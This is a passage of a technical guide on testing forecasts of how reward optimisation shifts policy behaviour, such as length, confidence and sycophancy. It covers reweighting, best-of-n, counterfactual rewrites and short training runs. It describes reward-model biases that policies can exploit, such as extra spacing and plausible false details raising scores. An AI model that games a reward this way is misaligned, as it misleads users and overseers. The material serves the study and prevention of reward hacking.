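A developer who monitored training with the same detector would see measured agreement fall by half while actual agreement became more than five times as common.

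## How to test and repair a forecast before the full training run

A developer can find many of these errors without a full training run. The checks that take the least compute reuse answers the developer has already sampled and scored. Others need a language model to rewrite answers, a short training run, or policies left over from earlier projects. Checks on existing answers can't entirely replace the others, because selecting among the base policy's answers doesn't show what gradient training will do.

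### Reweighting the stored answers

One can estimate the drift under an ideal tilt by weighting each stored answer by w = exp(λr) within its prompt and subtracting the feature's plain average from its weighted average. Repeating this for several values of λ gives a curve to compare with the straight line λΣb. If the curve departs from the line, the linear forecast would fail even under ideal training, because the reward is not linear in the features or because some kinds of answer have more variable scores than others.

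As λ grows, a few high-scoring answers take over the weighted average. The effective sample size measures roughly how many equally weighted answers would give an equally precise average:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals n if all n weights are equal, and 1 if a single answer has all the weight. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of exp(λr) is exp(λ²/2) and the mean of its square is exp(2λ²), so the effective size is about n · exp(−λ²). The KL divergence is λ²/2, so each additional nat divides the effective size by about 7.4.

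The shape of the reward matters as much as λ. The table shows what 10,000 answers to one prompt are worth in three cases: a normal reward, the reward that levels off with length (L − 0.25L²), and the case where 20% of answers endorse a false claim and have lower but more variable scores.

| λ | Normal reward | Reward that levels off | Agreement with more variable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 | 6,756 | 2,286 |
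| 2 | 183 | 4,446 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3,252 | almost 0 |

For the levelling reward, the linear forecast is too high by a factor of two at λ = 2, and reweighting easily reveals the error. In the agreement example, the test has to be run at a lower λ. At λ = 1, the linear forecast is that agreement falls from 20% to 12%, but the reweighted answers would put it at about 22%. The standard error would be about one percentage point, which is small enough to reject the forecast. At λ = 2, where agreement exceeds 50%, the same 10,000 answers are nearly useless for this test.

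An effective size computed from the sample can be far too large. For the normal reward at λ = 3, the formula gives 1.2, but a typical sample of 10,000 would give about 40, because the sum of squared weights should come mostly from answers that score around 6 and the sample contains none. The developer should therefore also watch the weighted average of the reward. This average cannot exceed the highest score in the sample, so if it stops rising as λ increases, the sample has too few high-scoring answers.

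The calculation also applies to each prompt separately. Spreading 10,000 answers over 200 prompts leaves 50 per prompt, with an effective sample size of 18 at λ = 1 and about one at λ = 2. Adding more prompts doesn't fix this, because an estimate from very few answers per prompt is biased towards no change. With a single answer per prompt, the weighted and plain averages are identical, so the predicted drift is zero.

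### Fitting the regression where the policy will end up

The same weights can repair the regression. Weighting each answer's squared error by exp(λr) gives the coefficients for the tilted policy's outputs. For the levelling reward at λ = 2, the slope for length falls from 1 to 0.5, and the variance of length also falls to 0.5. Their product, 0.25, is the rate at which mean length is still increasing with λ.

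To forecast the total drift, the developer has to average these rates over the whole path from 0 to λ. The rates at λ = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.44 and 0.25. Combining them by Simpson's rule, which gives the middle rate four times the weight of each of the others, predicts a drift of 1.01 standard deviations. The exact drift is 1.00, and the unweighted forecast was 2.00.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses how strongly to weight such a fit. In its mathematical model, an output is a list of independent normal variables, and the true reward is a polynomial in one hidden combination of them and has an upper limit. A small neural network has to find that combination and then learn how the reward depends on it. The team judges the fit by the true reward that the resulting tilted policy earns.

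They use separate weightings for the two stages. While the network is learning the hidden combination, very strong weighting would concentrate the fit on a few misleading high scores. The team proves that a moderate strength, which needn't shrink as the number of variables grows, is enough for a constant fraction of the network's units to learn the combination. After that, stronger weighting can bring the policy closer to the best outputs, but it also amplifies estimation errors, so only a limited range of λ is safe. The range is narrower if the weights come from an imperfect substitute for the true reward.

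A developer could follow the same order, first choosing the features using little or no weighting, then increasing the weighting to estimate their slopes, and stopping when the effective sample size gets too small. The theorems cover a single hidden combination of Gaussian variables, so they don't provide a numerical limit for a chatbot.

### Best-of-n with rising n

Best-of-n tests the forecast by selecting the highest-reward answers instead of relying on estimated weights. A developer with 64 answers per prompt can test every n up to 64 without sampling more. Averaging over all subsets of size n reduces noise for small n. At n = 64 there is only one selected answer per prompt, so with 200 prompts the average drift has a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations.

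The distance from the base policy follows from the weighting n·U^(n−1), where U is the answer's reward quantile. The logarithm of U averages −1/n among the winners, so

KL ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and otherwise usually gives an upper bound. Suppose a program grades answers as pass or fail, and half of the base policy's answers pass. Best-of-64 then almost always returns a passing answer, but the KL divergence is only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.2. This is because passing answers all get the same score, so selection doesn't change their relative probabilities.

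For jointly Gaussian features and reward, each feature should rise in proportion to the winner's average reward. For the developer's r = L + 0.2C, the forecasts in standard deviations are:

| n | KL, nats | Winner's average reward | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | 2.32 | 1.66 |

A failure shows up as a change in the ratio of feature drift to reward gain as n increases. The developer needs to test several values of n, including large ones, because the reversal in the agreement example appears only above about n = 8.

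Best-of-n always selects from answers written by the policy before optimisation, and it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. The earlier trick, which occurs once in 10,000 answers, can therefore appear in at most 0.6% of best-of-64 outputs. The ideal tilt raised that share to 69%, but best-of-n at the same KL divergence (n = 812) could raise it to at most 8%.

Best-of-n also treats each prompt separately, unlike training. Wen and colleagues split their comparison of reward models by type of prompt. A reward model's accuracy on maths had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of best-of-n on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for its accuracy on other types. With PPO, the correlation for maths accuracy was only 0.15, lower than for any other type. They suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. A developer who runs best-of-n only on maths prompts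 could miss such an influence.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction to a reward with best-of-n or training from at least two starting policies, and reporting the drift in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The same advice applies to forecasts. If two starting policies give different covariances for the same reward, the developer can't apply the forecast to a third policy without new samples.

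### Rewriting answers and scoring them again

Before subtracting a coefficient from the reward, the developer should check that the coefficient measures an effect of the feature itself. The developer can test this by having a language model rewrite answers to change that feature, but the model's other edits may also affect the score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting every answer twice. If an answer has the feature, a language model first removes it and then puts it back, and the estimate compares the two rewritten versions:

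effect = r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)

Both versions have passed through the rewriting model, so its habits should affect both scores equally.

They tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening as instructed but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have implied that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gave an effect of zero. As the team added more typos, the errors of the single-rewrite estimate and of a plain comparison of averages grew, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

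In a second test, they measured how length affected a sentiment classifier, which should hardly respond to it. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. The estimate from the plain comparison changed a great deal, the one from the single rewrite drifted slightly, and the one from the double rewrite stayed stable.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the rewriting model's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for confidence, because making an answer more cautious usually adds words and making it more confident removes them. A second rewrite therefore won't cancel the effect of length.

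On several leading reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller ones for sentiment. One model, NCSOFT, was meant to reduce the biases of another, FsfairX. According to the double rewrites, its length bias had improved less than it seemed, and the changes may have led it to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

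Reber and colleagues separately estimate the effects of adding and removing a feature, which can differ. If the base policy rarely flatters, the effect of adding flattery to ordinary answers is more informative. They also say it isn't clear how these effects translate into a trained model's behaviour, so an effect of zero doesn't invalidate a forecast of drift. It does mean that the forecast depends on the feature staying correlated with something that earns reward, and that subtracting the coefficient would penalise a feature that doesn't affect the reward.

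Later methods use rewrites to find and correct biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers seven response attributes and edits the final layer of the reward model. Each attribute has a measurable text signal, and most have controlled rewrites in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filters them with counterfactual tests. Six possible routes to reward hacking remained after filtering. Fine-tuning on data built from such explanations improved three reward models on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking. Those benchmarks test reward models, so the gains don't show what a policy would learn from the corrected rewards.

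### Searching for features that nobody listed

A natural first step is for the developer to read, for each prompt, the answers with the largest positive and negative residuals, guess what distinguishes them, add that property to the regression and refit. This works for properties that are common in the sample, but not for very rare exploits.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to guess which attributes a reward model favours. One model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes attributes that seem to accompany high scores. Another rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model favours most and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favours least, generates variations of them, and repeats. The final tests use rewriting models from three companies to limit the side effects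 of rewriting.

The search covered 20 topics on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. On unseen prompts, the reward model significantly favoured 10 of the 17, while the judge significantly disfavoured the same 10.

One surprising candidate was putting three spaces between words. A typo in one sampled answer prompted tests of spelling errors and then repeated words, both of which lowered the score. Extra spacing, which was tested next, raised it. Another candidate was an uncited quotation from a named official in answers about invented events, which led the team to test false details more generally. Adding plausible false details to such answers raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred these versions only 16% of the time.

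To estimate what the search might miss, the team planted known biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for starting with "Sure" or for using lists. The first round of proposals often named the right attribute even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. This round did best when only some answers had the attribute, and worse when nearly all or nearly none did. Each condition had only ten trials. Thirteen topics had no confirmed candidate, which suggests that the search had not found everything.

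A forecaster should keep the attributes that the search discards because the judge likes them. Training will increase those too, and they can change the behaviour of a listed feature. The forecaster should also multiply each effect by p(1 − p), where p is the attribute's prevalence under the base policy. In one round of the search, triple spacing raised the score by 0.41. If one answer in 10,000 had it, the first-order forecast would be that its prevalence rises by only 0.004 percentage points per unit λ. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found because its outputs are so unlikely to contain them. They still think these biases are worth knowing about, since it's hard to predict which will appear during training.

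Candidate features can also come from preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text by a small number of active features from a large learned set. They then look for features that predict which answer people chose. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten such features accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

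Movva and colleagues found that users of the LMArena comparison site tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. Features like this one describe people's votes, but a reward model trained on those votes may have learned something else, so the developer still has to measure each feature's covariance with that model's reward.

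Applying sparse autoencoders directly to a reward model has been less successful. Riggs and Brinkmann's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that its method did not find all the features relevant to the reward. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also had little success in initial experiments of this kind.

### A short training run

Only training can show whether the policy separates features that still occur together after selection. To check this, the developer trains for a fraction of the planned run with the same algorithm and settings, samples new answers to the same prompts, and repeats the regression on those answers.

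The covariances are more useful to compare than the individual coefficients. In the earlier example of words and claims, the difference between two estimates of the same coefficient has a standard error of 0.45, so a change from +0.4 to −0.3 might be sampling error. Each covariance has a standard error of only about 0.10.

If a covariance changes sign by more than two standard errors, the developer should drop the forecast of that feature's direction beyond the point the short run reached. For changes in size, let c₀ be the covariance at the start, c₁ the covariance after a short run to λ₁, and λ_T the planned strength. If the covariance keeps changing at the same rate, the true drift will differ from the first-order forecast c₀λ_T by the proportion

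½ · (λ_T/λ₁) · (c₁/c₀ − 1)

Suppose the developer can accept an error of 25%. If the covariance changes by more than 25% in a short run to half the planned λ, the developer should discard the forecast of size. For a run to a quarter of the planned λ, the limit is 12.5%. With the levelling reward, a forecast for λ = 2 would fail this test, because the covariance has already dropped by 36% at λ = 0.5, nearly three times the limit.

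A yes/no feature's covariance with reward also changes with the feature's prevalence, so the developer should instead compare the difference in average reward between answers with and without the feature, and forecast the log odds that it appears.

Two further calculations can reveal changes in features that the regression doesn't include. With rewards standardised within each prompt, an ideal tilt that raises the average reward by one standard deviation has a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats. If the short run used 2 nats for the same gain, most of the policy's movement didn't raise the reward. The developer can also apply the original regression to the new answers and measure how much of the gain in reward it leaves unexplained. Under weak reweighting, this share should be 1 − R². If R² was 0.7 and 80% of the gain is unexplained instead of 30%, the policy is probably raising the reward through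 a feature missing from the regression.

A control run with the scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt can show what the algorithm does without any information from the reward. Such a run would have helped to interpret the gains from random rewards on maths benchmarks. The control won't reveal effects that depend on which answers are correct, such as GRPO's tendency to lengthen wrong answers.

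The developer should use more than one random seed and also test on prompts unlike the training prompts, such as the trivia questions that exposed the damage from the length penalty. But a short run can end before the policy starts to exploit a bias, so a match with the forecast supports it only up to the KL divergence the run reached.

### Combining policies from earlier runs

A developer who has already trained policies on other rewards can try the method of *PoEM*, which combines them into a preview of the new one. For each earlier policy π_k, it computes the log-ratio log(π_k/π₀), which measures how much more probable an answer has become than under the base policy π₀. It then regresses the new reward on these log-ratios, centring both within each prompt, and uses the fitted weights α_k to generate text from

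log π_new = log π₀ + Σ α_k · log(π_k/π₀) + constant

one token at a time. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every earlier policy is an ideal tilt, the formula is exact for whole answers. Applying it token by token is an approximation.

This is also a reward–feature regression, but its features are changes that training has produced. The combined policy can therefore include side effects of shared parameters that a regression on length and confidence would miss. The policy also produces complete answers, so the developer can read them and measure any property, including unlisted ones.

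The team compared the previews with policies trained on the new rewards, using language models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. When a reward combined correctness in maths with answer length, the preview came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single earlier policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. For combinations of learned reward models, the previews achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from training.

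A preview can match the trained policy's reward without matching the policy itself. With 20 programmatic rewards and GRPO, the preview was closer than the base policy to the trained policy in all 32 combinations tested. When the team trained the policies offline with direct preference optimisation, the preview was closer in only 13 of 32, although the previews still reached similar rewards.

Before generating any text, the developer can check coverage, which is the R² of the regression on held-out answers. The team tested this check by predicting each policy from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the base policy was. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. Coverage works best for comparing rewards within one set of policies,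 because in another set it was close to zero for rewards on which the previews still recovered more than half of the gain.

The team has not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects, such as rare failures absent from the scored sample. It warns that a new reward may have exploits outside that sample even if coverage is high. It also kept the training prompts fixed, so a developer who changes the prompts along with the reward has no evidence that the preview will work.

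### A report for one feature

The results are easiest to use if the developer records how far each check went for each feature. The invented report below covers confidence, again with r = L + 0.2C, but now with a residual whose standard deviation is 1. The regression has an R² of 0.56. The reward is standardised, and all drifts are in standard deviations.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecast | +0.53 per unit λ, or +1.06 for the planned run (λ = 2, about 2 nats) |
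| Sample | 200 prompts, 64 answers each, from the base policy |
| Reweighting | +0.52 at λ = 1, where the answers to each prompt are worth about 24; no useful check at λ = 2, where they are worth about one |
| Best-of-16 (1.8 nats) | Forecast +0.94, measured +0.92 |
| Double rewriting | Adding confidence raises the reward by 0.13, close to its coefficient |
| Short run (λ = 1, 0.5 nats) | Forecast +0.53, measured +0.40; covariance with reward fell from 0.53 to 0.27, with a standard error of 0.03 |
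| Other listed feature | Length: forecast +0.74, measured +0.95 |
| Unlisted features monitored | No clear change in refusals, answers at the token limit or accuracy on trivia; 32% of the reward gain was outside the regression, compared with 44% expected |
| Verdict | Confidence will probably rise. The size forecast is void beyond 0.5 nats; the revised range for λ = 2 is +0.54 to +0.67 |

The forecast matched the results of selection but not those of training, so nonlinearity in the reward is an unlikely cause of the mismatch. The network more probably learned to write longer answers without making them correspondingly more confident, which would also explain the extra growth in length. The lower end of the revised range applies if the covariance keeps falling at the same rate, and the upper end applies if it stays at 0.27. If the developer still wants to limit confidence, they should use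 the short run's answers to set any penalty, because the correlation between confidence and length that produced most of the original forecast has begun to weaken.
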